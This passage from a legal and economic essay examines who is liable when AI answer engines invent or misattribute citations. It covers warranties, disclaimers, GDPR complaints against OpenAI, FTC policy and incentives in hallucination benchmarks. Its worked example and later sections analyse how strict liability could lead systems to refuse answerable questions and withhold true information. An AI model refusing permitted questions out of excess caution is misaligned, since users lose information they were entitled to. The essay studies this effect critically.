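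Business customers accept similar terms but have more bargaining power. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers are "solely responsible" for checking whether output is accurate enough for their purposes. But according to Bloomberg Government, companies that buy AI services now demand indemnities, which would require the AI company to cover their losses from defamation and misinformation claims. A hospital group may be able to negotiate a promise about accurate citations, while an individual has to accept the standard terms. European and British consumer law restricts such terms more tightly.

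### Promises in advertising

Express promises are harder to disclaim than implied warranties. The law supplies an implied warranty when the parties have not addressed quality, so a seller can prevent it by clearly disclaiming it. But a seller chooses to make an express promise, often to win the sale. Under UCC section 2-316(1), a court must read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can, and if it can't, the disclaimer has no effect. According to the official comment, this rule protects buyers from "unexpected and unbargained language of disclaimer".

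Suppose a company advertises that "every answer links to a page that supports it", but states in its terms that it makes no promise about citations. No reasonable reading reconciles the two statements, so the advertised promise should prevail. Virginia's UCITA is clearer about promotional claims, because a company's promise to its customer, "including by advertising", can create an express warranty.

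Perplexity has come close to promising that its citations are accurate. In a January 2024 blog post quoted by Contrary Research, which publishes reports on private companies, chief executive Aravind Srinivas wrote that users get "instant, reliable answers to any question with complete sources and citations included" and do not need to click on different links or compare answers. A company that tells customers this would be in an awkward position if it later blamed a user for not opening a link.

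Not every part of that statement is a warranty. "Reliable" is vague enough for a court to dismiss as sales talk. So is a slogan such as "answers with sources you can trust", which could mean that the engine cites reputable newspapers or that it reports them correctly. "Complete sources and citations included" is more specific. A user could argue that an answer does not include its source if the citation leads to an unrelated page. Perplexity could reply that it promised to provide citations, not that each one would be right.

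Descriptions of what a subscription includes can also create warranties. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, reports that Perplexity offers paying subscribers dozens of "extensive, direct source links" per query, against one or two "surface-level" citations for users of the free version. A subscriber who regularly received dead links could argue that the service did not match its description. This is probably the easiest warranty claim to prove, because showing that a link is dead doesn't require interpreting an article. The claim is worth little, however, since the subscriber's direct loss is at most part of the subscription fee.

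A company's best defence to a claim over advertising is that the promise never became part of the contract. OpenAI, for example, states in its terms that they contain "the entire agreement" between the company and the user. Under the parol evidence rule, a court usually will not let a party use earlier statements to contradict a written contract that the parties intended to be complete. The rule often defeats claims based on what a salesperson said before the buyer signed, and section 2-316(1) is expressly subject to it. Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the rule when a consumer has relied on public advertising and clicked through a long standard contract.

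A promise in the terms themselves avoids this problem. Google introduces its warranty disclaimer by saying, "We built our reputation on providing useful, reliable services like Google Search and Maps". Two sentences later, it begins the "specific legal language" in which it disclaims any promise of reliability. A user would struggle to argue that the sentence about reputation is a warranty, because it is general and the disclaimer follows so closely. The passage does illustrate how companies try to benefit from users' trust without accepting legal responsibility for it.

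The user must also show that the promise was part of the bargain. Someone who subscribed after reading the advertisement has a good case, but someone who signed up in 2026 and never saw a 2024 blog post has a poor one. If the engine is a service outside UCITA, the user would have to rely on ordinary contract law, which also enforces specific promises but lacks section 2-316's rule on disclaimers.

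### Negligent misrepresentation

A user can sometimes recover for careless false information without proving a warranty. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that fails to take reasonable care and supplies false information to guide others in their business dealings is liable for the money they lose by justifiably relying on it. The user does not need to have paid, as long as the company has a financial interest in the transaction. A search engine that earns money from advertising may well have such an interest.

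The modern English rule comes from the House of Lords' 1963 decision in Hedley Byrne v Heller. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether a client called Easipower could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower then went into liquidation, and the agency lost more than £17,000.

The Lords held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. But the agency lost because Heller had stated that its reply was "without responsibility", and the agency could not accept the information while ignoring that condition.

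This is the best precedent for AI companies that rely on disclaimers, since their terms of service deny responsibility in a similar way. But Heller's disclaimer was attached to a particular letter, and its readers worked in business and understood what it meant. "AI responses may include mistakes" warns of errors but does not deny responsibility for them. The denial is in the terms of service, which many users have never read. English courts can also now refuse to enforce an unreasonable disclaimer of this kind.

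American courts have been reluctant to apply the rule to mass information services. In Daniel v. Dow Jones (1987), a subscriber to an early online news service lost money on an investment after reading a report that did not make clear its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York judge dismissed the claim because the subscriber's relationship with Dow Jones was no closer than a newspaper reader's relationship with the publisher. If such a relationship were enough, one careless sentence could make a publisher liable to everyone who acted on it.

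This reasoning applies less well to an answer engine. Dow Jones sent the same report to all its subscribers and did not know how any of them would use it. An answer engine writes a reply to one person, who may have explained the decision they are making. A court would still ask whether the user was justified in cancelling a contract because of a single answer, after agreeing to verify the engine's output. The user's best reply is that the answer cited a newspaper, so it seemed that someone else had already checked the claim.

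A Canadian tribunal accepted a comparable argument in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. It linked to a page on the airline's website which said that customers could not claim the discount after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

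Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the airline was treating part of its own website as a separate legal entity. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, which gave Moffatt roughly the discount the chatbot had described.

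The chatbot made a simple misattribution by linking to a page that contradicted its answer. Like the Munich court and Judge Durkin in Keene v. Google, the tribunal doubted that people should have to check a confident answer against its source.

Moffatt is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. Air Canada was describing its own prices to a customer who had good reason to think the airline knew them, and the tribunal did not have to consider a warning that the chatbot might be wrong. An answer engine mostly describes events that its operator knows nothing about. But when it cites a page it has retrieved, the operator's system has the text of that page, just as Air Canada had its fare rules. A court could therefore expect the operator to take more care in reporting what the page says than in checking whether it is true.

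### Why the doctor and the newspaper are outside the contract

Under the rule of privity, a contract normally protects only the people who made it, and neither the doctor nor the newspaper bought anything from the AI company. If the company promised the user accurate citations, it broke that promise, even though the false citation may have hurt the doctor and the newspaper more than the user.

Section 2-318 of the UCC relaxes this rule for goods, and states can choose among three versions. The narrowest extends a warranty to the buyer's family, household and guests if they suffer personal injury. Another covers any individual whom the seller could reasonably expect the goods to affect, but only for personal injury. The broadest also covers companies and is not limited to personal injury. California, whose law governs OpenAI's and Google's terms, has not adopted section 2-318.

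Read literally, the broadest version might help the doctor, since anyone can foresee that a false accusation will affect the person it names. Minnesota, where Wolf River Electric is suing Google, has such a version. But in Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing v. Nishika (1997), the state's highest court held that people who never bought, used or otherwise acquired the goods cannot use it to recover lost profits alone. Wolf River's cancelled contracts are losses of that kind. The company would also have to show that an AI Overview counts as a good.

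UCITA's protection is no broader. In the Code of Virginia, a warranty extends beyond the customer to people for whose benefit the supplier intends to provide the information, and who use it in the way the supplier intended. This rule might cover employees whose company buys a research tool for them. But the doctor did not use the answer, and nobody produced it for the doctor's benefit. Google's terms also state that they create no legal rights for other people or organisations.

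The newspaper is also not a party to the user's contract, even though its reporting may be the reason the user trusted the answer. A publisher that licenses its articles to an AI company has its own contract, in which it could demand accurate attribution and a right to compensation for invented articles. Smaller publishers without licensing deals have no contract in which to demand these terms.

The doctor and the newspaper are not parties to the user's contract, so they cannot enforce it and are not bound by its terms. The user can agree to a $100 cap on liability, to arbitration or to bear the risk of false output, but cannot give up the doctor's right to sue for defamation or the newspaper's rights under trademark law. A company can still cite its terms as context, as OpenAI did in Walters, but it cannot enforce them as a waiver against someone who never agreed to them.

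Companies can use their contracts to pass some of the cost of a claim on to users. Anthropic requires consumers to indemnify it for claims arising from their use of its services. If the doctor sued Anthropic over an answer to a user, the company could in theory ask that user to pay its legal costs and any damages. A court might well refuse to enforce this against a consumer who had only asked a question. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, and Google only from business users who break the law or its terms. None of these clauses reduces what the doctor can claim from the company.

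The doctor may also have an account with the same answer engine. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" its terms or services, so the company could argue that a doctor who once used ChatGPT for something unrelated must arbitrate a defamation claim over an answer it gave someone else. Google could make a similar argument about its liability cap, since almost everyone has used Google. A court should be reluctant to accept either argument. The doctor's claim does not depend on anything the doctor did as a user, and few people who accept terms of service would expect to give up their right to sue over false statements made about them to other people.

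## Which duties of accuracy survive any disclaimer?

American companies can exclude most warranties because the law largely lets sellers and buyers decide who bears the risk of a faulty product, but other legislation limits that freedom. In the European Union, consumers can insist on a digital service of reasonable quality even if the terms of service promise nothing, and people can demand that a company correct false information about them. In the United States, regulators can act against a company that exaggerates its product's accuracy, even if the small print is truthful.

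Of these rules, only data protection law gives someone like the doctor a right to accuracy itself, and no regulator appears to have enforced that right against an answer engine yet. None of them gives the newspaper much protection.

### Quality standards in EU consumer law

*Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets minimum standards for digital content and services that businesses supply to consumers. Consumers are people acting outside their trade or profession, so a patient looking up a doctor would qualify, but a hospital manager doing so for work would not. EU countries have applied the rules through their own laws since January 2022.

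Article 3 extends the rules to consumers who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal obligations. The rules probably cover someone who opens a free ChatGPT account and lets OpenAI train its models on the conversations, but may not cover someone who searches Google without signing in. According to the directive's recitals, the rules do not normally apply if the company collects only metadata such as browsing history, or if a person sees advertisements without making a contract.

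The service must match what the contract promises (Article 7). It must also be fit for the purposes for which people normally use such services, and have the qualities that are normal for its type and that a consumer may reasonably expect (Article 8).

A company can fall below the standard in Article 8 of the European Union directive only if it meets both conditions in Article 8(5). When the consumer makes the contract, the company must specifically tell them that a particular characteristic of the service departs from the standard. The consumer must then "expressly and separately" accept this, for example by ticking a box. Under Article 22, a contract term that takes away these rights before the consumer has reported a problem does not bind the consumer.

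The usual disclaimers fail this test. A user accepts a clause about inaccurate output along with dozens of others in a single click, so the acceptance is not separate. The disclaimer under an answer appears only after the user has made the contract, and "AI responses may include mistakes" does not identify a particular characteristic.

A company might succeed in disclaiming accurate citations with an unticked box at sign-up beside the words "I accept that the pages cited in answers may not support them". EU law therefore allows such a disclaimer, but only in wording that would put off many customers. The company would still have to keep any specific promises in the contract, because Article 8(5) affects only the general standard.

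### How accurate should a consumer expect citations to be?

Article 8 does not set an error rate, and the Court of Justice of the EU does not appear to have ruled on how accurate an AI answer must be. A company could argue, as in an American warranty claim, that some citation errors are normal for this type of service, and a consumer who expected perfection would lose.

What consumers can reasonably expect depends on the kind of error. Simple programs can catch dead links and invented quotations, so consumers can expect an engine to avoid both. A court would probably tolerate some inaccurate paraphrases because they are harder to detect. It could rule either way on the 11% of claims in AI Overviews that the Washington University team found to lack proper support.

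Advertising can raise the standard, because Article 8 takes a company's public statements into account. A company that has advertised "complete sources and citations" must provide them unless it shows that it did not know of the statement, that it had corrected the statement in time, or that the statement could not have influenced the consumer. In an American warranty claim, by contrast, the user may have to prove that the advertisement was part of the bargain.

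A court should give little weight to an argument a company might make, that its general warnings lower what consumers can reasonably expect and so it does not need their separate consent. People's expectations do depend on what they know about a product, but if a routine notice were enough, no company would ever need to rely on Article 8(5).

If the service falls short of the standard, a consumer can first ask the company to fix it for free. If that fails, a subscriber can claim a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. A user who pays with data can only end the contract. During a subscription, the company has to prove that the service met the standard, so the user needs less of the expert evidence that Walters lacked.

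The directive leaves damages to national law. In Germany, the user could seek compensation for the money owed to the doctor, unless the company proved that it was not at fault. Consumer associations can also sue to stop a practice or to get compensation for a group.

At least one regulator has asked an AI company for clearer warnings rather than more accurate answers. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations. It closed the case about six months later, after DeepSeek promised to make its warnings clearer.

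### The British rules

The digital content rules in Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 apply only if the consumer paid for the content or got it with something else they paid for. Ministers can extend the rules to content that people get in exchange for their data, but they do not appear to have done so.

Under sections 34 to 36, the content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for any purpose the consumer told the company about, and as described. Section 47 stops a company from excluding these duties. But under section 34, a defect does not count against quality if the company specifically drew the consumer's attention to it before the contract. This condition is easier to meet than the EU's, because the consumer does not have to accept the defect separately. A prominent message at sign-up warning that cited pages may not support the answers might be enough. The Act's official explanatory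 notes also say that complex software often has some bugs, which would help a company defend an occasional bad citation.

A court might treat an answer engine as a service instead. The company would then have to use reasonable care and skill, and it could not exclude that duty or limit its liability to less than the price paid. Either way, the user can seek a remedy such as a repair or a price reduction, and sometimes damages. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer protection law.

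### The right to accurate personal data

European consumer law does not help the doctor, who has no contract with the company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does, because it protects any living person the information identifies, whether or not they use the service. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and requires a company to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, and a company normally has a month to respond to a request.

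The doctor can use these rights without showing damage to reputation, so they cover misattributions that defamation law does not, such as an invented quotation in which the doctor praises a diet. A reporter whose name appears on an invented article could also use them, but the newspaper could not, because the GDPR does not protect companies.

The doctor can complain to a national data protection authority, which can order a correction. It can also impose a fine of up to 4% of global annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes. Alternatively, the doctor can sue for compensation, including for distress. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the distress does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, though the claimant must prove actual harm.

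A company probably cannot avoid these duties by claiming the protection that EU law gives to hosting services. In December 2025 the Court of Justice rejected that defence in a case about a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace.

AI companies have a better argument in the wording of Article 5(1)(d), which ties accuracy to "the purposes for which" a company processes the data. The UK's data protection regulator told AI developers in 2024 that the accuracy required of a model's output depends on the model's purpose. A company might say, as its notices explain, that a language model's purpose is to produce likely text. That defence is reasonable for a tool that writes short stories but poor for an answer engine, because people use an answer engine to learn facts about others and the company presents sources in support of its answers.

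In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities found that ChatGPT's warnings were useful for preventing misunderstandings but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take the output as factual anyway. The task force's report does not bind any court, but it is the closest thing to an official European answer on disclaimers.

### The complaints against OpenAI

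The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, OpenAI admitted that it could not correct false information and called factual accuracy "an area of active research". OpenAI could block answers about the person only by blocking true information as well.

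OpenAI had told the Italian data protection authority much the same a year earlier. The authority had blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because of false personal data. It lifted the block after OpenAI made several changes, one of which let people request the deletion of false information that OpenAI could not correct.

noyb (2025) sent the second complaint, about a far worse error, to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim and is not a public figure, had typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), the reply was that Holmen had murdered two sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer was more believable because it included Holmen's real home town and the correct number of children.

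ChatGPT told users to check important information. In noyb's *AI hallucinations*, the group's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli replied that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". She is right, because a company cannot escape the GDPR's accuracy principle by telling customers that it may not comply. A warning could at most affect how accurate the data must be for its purpose.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it was reviewing the complaint and working to reduce hallucinations. It said the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, from before it had online search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT now searches the web for information about people, but argues that a company cannot just hide false data from users while still processing it internally.

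Regulators disagree about that objection. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply only to a system's inputs and outputs. The EU's data protection board said later that year that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model. The dispute matters less for misattribution, because a sentence accusing a named doctor is personal data once it appears in an answer.

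Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the first was filed. The doctor's right is strong in law but can be slow to enforce, whereas a defamation court can issue an injunction within months, as the publishers in Munich found.

### Misleading claims about accuracy in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's right to accurate personal information. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce that section, so the doctor, the newspaper and the user can complain to the agency but cannot sue under it.

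The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency looks at the overall impression, and fine print does not cure a misleading one. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) collects the authorities for this rule, including Removatron v. FTC (1989), which concerned a machine that supposedly removed hair permanently. In that case, a federal appeals court held that a disclaimer is adequate only if it is prominent and clear enough to change what the advertisement appears to claim.

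A company that advertises reliable citations therefore cannot rely on a disclaimer to the contrary in its terms of service. This rule is stricter than contract law, where a clause making the terms the entire agreement may override the advertised claim.

The FTC has applied these principles to several AI companies. Workado claimed its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy, but the real figure was 53%, according to the privacy organisation EPIC (2025). Sayyed also lists cases against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and Evolv, which sold weapons scanners. All of these cases concerned what the company told customers its product could do, not an individual wrong result. The FTC usually orders the company to stop making the claim. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

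Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. An answer engine that advertised a false citation error rate could face the same kind of claim.

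### The FTC's draft policy on "truthful outputs"

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement about accuracy in AI. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025 because of state laws that, in the order's words, require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The draft mainly targets companies that secretly steer their models towards ideological goals. It also suggests that federal law could override state laws requiring such changes, including Colorado's law on AI discrimination.

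The draft repeats the existing rule on disclaimers and makes it more specific. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) explains that the more a notice conflicts with what consumers reasonably expect, the more prominent and persistent it must be. The FTC also cites a finding that consumers accept AI output unchecked more than 90% of the time, which undermines the argument that a warning leads users to verify answers.

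But the draft largely exempts hallucinations. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), errors caused by technological limits do not by themselves violate Section 5, although misleading claims about their frequency may. An engine could therefore credit a newspaper with an invented story without violating Section 5, as long as the company had been honest about the error rate.

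The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general objected to this exemption. They wrote that hallucinations may eventually become "abatable outputs stemming from developers' design choices". Dead links and invented quotations are arguably abatable already, because simple checks can catch them.

Sayyed, a former FTC official, supports the exemption and would expand it. Sayyed considers much of the marketing that the FTC quotes, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", too vague to mislead anyone, and would limit enforcement to verifiable matters, including whether a system "consulted identified sources". That limit would exclude disputes about opinion and tone but not false citations, which are easy to verify. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, is more sceptical. It examined what the major AI companies tell users and concluded that the FTC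 may have no viable basis for enforcing the policy.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it since. Even a final statement would not bind courts. The agency's attitude may also be changing. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that companies should not avoid liability by talking about AI agents as if they were people. But his remarks came after break-ins by AI agents at other companies and did not concern false answers.

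### What the states can do

State consumer laws matter more to individuals than Section 5 does, because most of them allow private lawsuits. In Massachusetts, for example, a consumer who proves a knowing violation can recover two or three times their losses. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act voids any waiver of its protections. But a plaintiff has to show an unfair or deceptive practice, and a court may not regard one false answer as a practice.

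The attorneys general have taken a broad view of what these laws cover. In a letter dated 9 December 2025, they warned companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Apple about "sycophantic and delusional" output, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. Inside Investigator reports that 42 attorneys general signed the letter. Every false citation fits the letter's definition of delusional output, which Inside Investigator gives as "either false or likely to mislead the user".

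According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the letter restated companies' existing duties to warn users about risks and not to market defective products. It has no legal force, and it mainly concerns chatbots that harm children or encourage delusions. A court would be unlikely to accept that every false sentence breaks the law. But the letter does show that many state enforcers think companies have duties beyond warning users.

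### Product liability and the EU AI Act

Two recent EU laws leave most of these gaps open. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, does not require victims to prove fault, and does not let a company exclude its liability by contract. However, it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss or damage to reputation on their own, so the newspaper and the user have no claim under it.

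The doctor might have a claim under the directive if the accusation caused a medically recognised psychological illness. But under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company would argue that its answers are information too, while the doctor would blame the software that produced them.

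The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" only from high-risk systems, such as those designed to screen job applicants or assess credit. The duty would cover a tool for evaluating doctors who apply for hospital jobs, but normally not a general answer engine, even if both produced the same false claims about the same doctor. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but a company can comply even if the system's answers are false.

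## How would liability change what developers build?

A company that wants to avoid paying damages to a doctor over a false accusation can check the accusation against its source before showing it, or it can have its AI system refuse to answer questions about the doctor. But if a regulator really has fined the doctor for faking data, refusing to answer leaves patients uninformed. A good liability rule would make companies check more without making their systems refuse questions unnecessarily.

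*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could reduce it, any party exempt from liability will invest too little in doing so. With misattribution, the lowest-cost party is usually the company, because its system often has the source text when it writes the answer. Users could open the links, but each would have to repeat the same check. A doctor accused in such an answer can do nothing until someone mentions the accusation.

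### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an answer engine receives a million questions a year for which its draft answer contains a damaging claim about a named person. The company earns 10 cents per reply from advertising or subscriptions. Without checking, 2% of the claims, or 20,000, are false. Most of these cause no loss because nobody acts on them, but one in 1,000 costs its subject $25,000. Together, those 20 people lose $500,000 a year.

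The company can spend 3 cents per answer to run a program that compares each claim with its cited source. The program removes 16,000 of the false claims and no true ones, so only four people suffer losses. The company can also have the engine decline the 200,000 questions the program is least certain about. That would remove another 3,000 false claims and leave one person harmed, but it would withhold 197,000 true ones.

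The company's profit is its revenue minus the cost of checking and its expected liability. Expected liability is the number of false claims, times the chance that each leads to a successful lawsuit, times the damages. For now, assume that every victim sues and recovers the full loss whenever the law allows it.

If a disclaimer always works, the company owes nothing. It earns $100,000 by answering every question without checking the answers, and the program would cost $30,000 without saving it any money.

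Suppose that courts applying a negligence rule treat using the program as reasonable care. A company that doesn't use it has to pay $500,000, five times its revenue, while a company that does owes nothing, even to the four people it still harms, and keeps $70,000. The company that uses the program has no reason to decline any questions, since that would only reduce its revenue.

If the company is liable only after notice, it can spend less by blocking all answers about people who complain. Suppose 200 people have complained, and the engine then receives 100 more questions about each of them. For each person, it would repeat the false claim in ten answers. Ignoring the complaints would produce 2,000 false answers and cost $50,000 in damages. Checking all million answers would cost $30,000 and still leave $10,000 in expected damages. Paying staff $200 per complaint to investigate and correct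 the claim would cost $40,000. Blocking every answer about the 200 people would cost $2,000 in lost revenue, or $10 per person, so the company would correct a claim instead only if the correction cost less than $10.

Under strict liability, the company pays for every harmful falsehood, however careful it was. It loses $400,000 if it answers every question without checking, and $30,000 if it checks but still answers every question. If it checks and declines the 200,000 doubtful questions, it makes $25,000.

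| Rule | Most profitable choice | Profit | People harmed | True claims withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer always works | Answer everything unchecked | $100,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Negligence | Check and answer everything | $70,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Liability after notice | Answer unchecked, block people who complain | $98,000 | 18 | 18,000 |
| Strict liability | Check, and decline doubtful questions | $25,000 | 1 | 197,000 |

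In this example, negligence leads developers to check claims, while strict liability leads them both to check claims and to have their systems withhold some. Liability after notice mainly leads them to block output about people who complain. It also does not help the 18 people harmed by claims that nobody had reported.

These results depend heavily on how many victims sue and win. The company would save money by skipping the check if fewer than 6% did under negligence, or fewer than 7.5% under strict liability. Volokh had counted only nine American suits of this kind, so companies may currently behave much as they would if disclaimers always worked. Moderately weak enforcement could improve strict liability, because if between about 7.5% and 27% of victims won, the company would still check its answers but would no longer gain by declining the doubtful questions.

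Negligence works well here partly because the courts in the example know which check is reasonable. If they required a check that cost 12 cents per answer, the company would stop answering, because it earns only 10 cents from each. Negligence also gives the company no reason to prevent the remaining four injuries once it has met the standard, whereas under strict liability it would save $25,000 for each one it prevented.

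*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) raises two other concerns. If courts accept warnings as reasonable care, companies may write more boilerplate instead of improving accuracy. And if plaintiffs have to prove recklessness, companies may avoid finding out what their models output or why. A company that measured how often its engine produces false accusations would create evidence for the next plaintiff to use.

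### Why refusing to answer is cheap

If a disclaimer always protects the company from liability, the company can ignore the harm because it falls on outsiders. The doctor isn't a subscriber and so can't cancel, and users who never open the links don't know they have a reason to leave. Liability corrects this by making the company pay for the harm.

Even with liability, the company receives very little of the value of a true accusation. A patient who learns about a real fine may avoid a dangerous doctor, but the company still earns only 10 cents from the reply. Suppose each true claim is worth $1 to readers. The average false claim costs its subject $25, since one in 1,000 causes a $25,000 loss. If both effects count, the engine should answer whenever it is at least 96.2% sure. Under strict liability, however, the company weighs the $25 against its own 10 cents, so it answers only when it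 is at least 99.6% sure.

The claims in the doubtful answers are 98.5% reliable. By withholding them, the company prevents three injuries that would cost $75,000 in total, but it also withholds information worth $197,000.

Complaints make the imbalance worse because the company hears only from people who want an answer removed. A doctor who faked data has a strong incentive to complain about an accurate answer, while the patients it would have helped never learn what they missed.

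The best objection to this argument is that refusals annoy customers, who can switch to another answer engine. If each refusal cost the company more than about 28 cents in future business, it would do better to check and answer everything, even under strict liability. It would lose money on these questions but keep customers who also ask about other things. The cost of a refusal is therefore one of the most important unknowns, and it probably differs between a company whose main product is search and one that offers AI summaries as an extra.

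### Why models guess

Developers face pressure from competition on test scores as well as from courts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of these tests reward guessing. A model typically gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise its score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave partial credit.

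OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of difficult questions that Oumi also used. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

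Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

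Damages can work in the same way. In the worked example, a false claim does 25 times as much harm as a true one does good, and a penalty of 25 points gives the same 96.2% threshold. But a penalty high enough to stop a poor guesser may make declining every question its best strategy. Even with a one-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, so a model that declined every question would outscore both.

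Newer models have the same problem when the penalty is high. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers differ. When the questions stated no penalty for errors, this reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. When the questions stated the penalty, the remedy improved the models' scores at every penalty level. Liability could give developers a similar reason to adopt such methods, if they can roughly predict what an error will cost. A developer that cannot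 predict what a jury will award may be more cautious than the harm justifies.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. Under such grading, an engine that searches for a fine against the doctor and finds nothing is still rewarded for guessing.

### Can models decline only when they should?

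A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly. In a 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of AI leaderboards, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge, at 1%. It presumably declined most of the questions it could not answer. The most accurate model, a version of Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

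*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the same effect in two models with equal knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and Gemma of almost 59%. The difference arose because Llama declined more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 may have declined too often, each on about half of the questions.

A court or regulator that compared only error rates would favour the product that answered the fewest questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that researchers should compare models at the same answer rate. A model that answers only the 5% of questions it is most confident about may make almost no errors, but a rival might do as well if it answered equally few. The paper also notes that a model trained to decline questions tends to have a fixed answer rate, which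 instructions do little to change. This could make it hard to build a single model that answers freely about football but cautiously about accusations of fraud.

Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce errors without losing many correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for answering "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. *KGHaluBench* also recommends that a model that declines to answer should tell users where to find reliable information. In the doctor's case, the engine could link to the regulator's public register, which would be much more useful than a refusal.

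### How well can developers check citations?

The worked example assumes that a program can remove 80% of false claims for 3 cents each. In practice, checks for dead links are cheap and effective, but less is known about checks on whether a page supports a claim.

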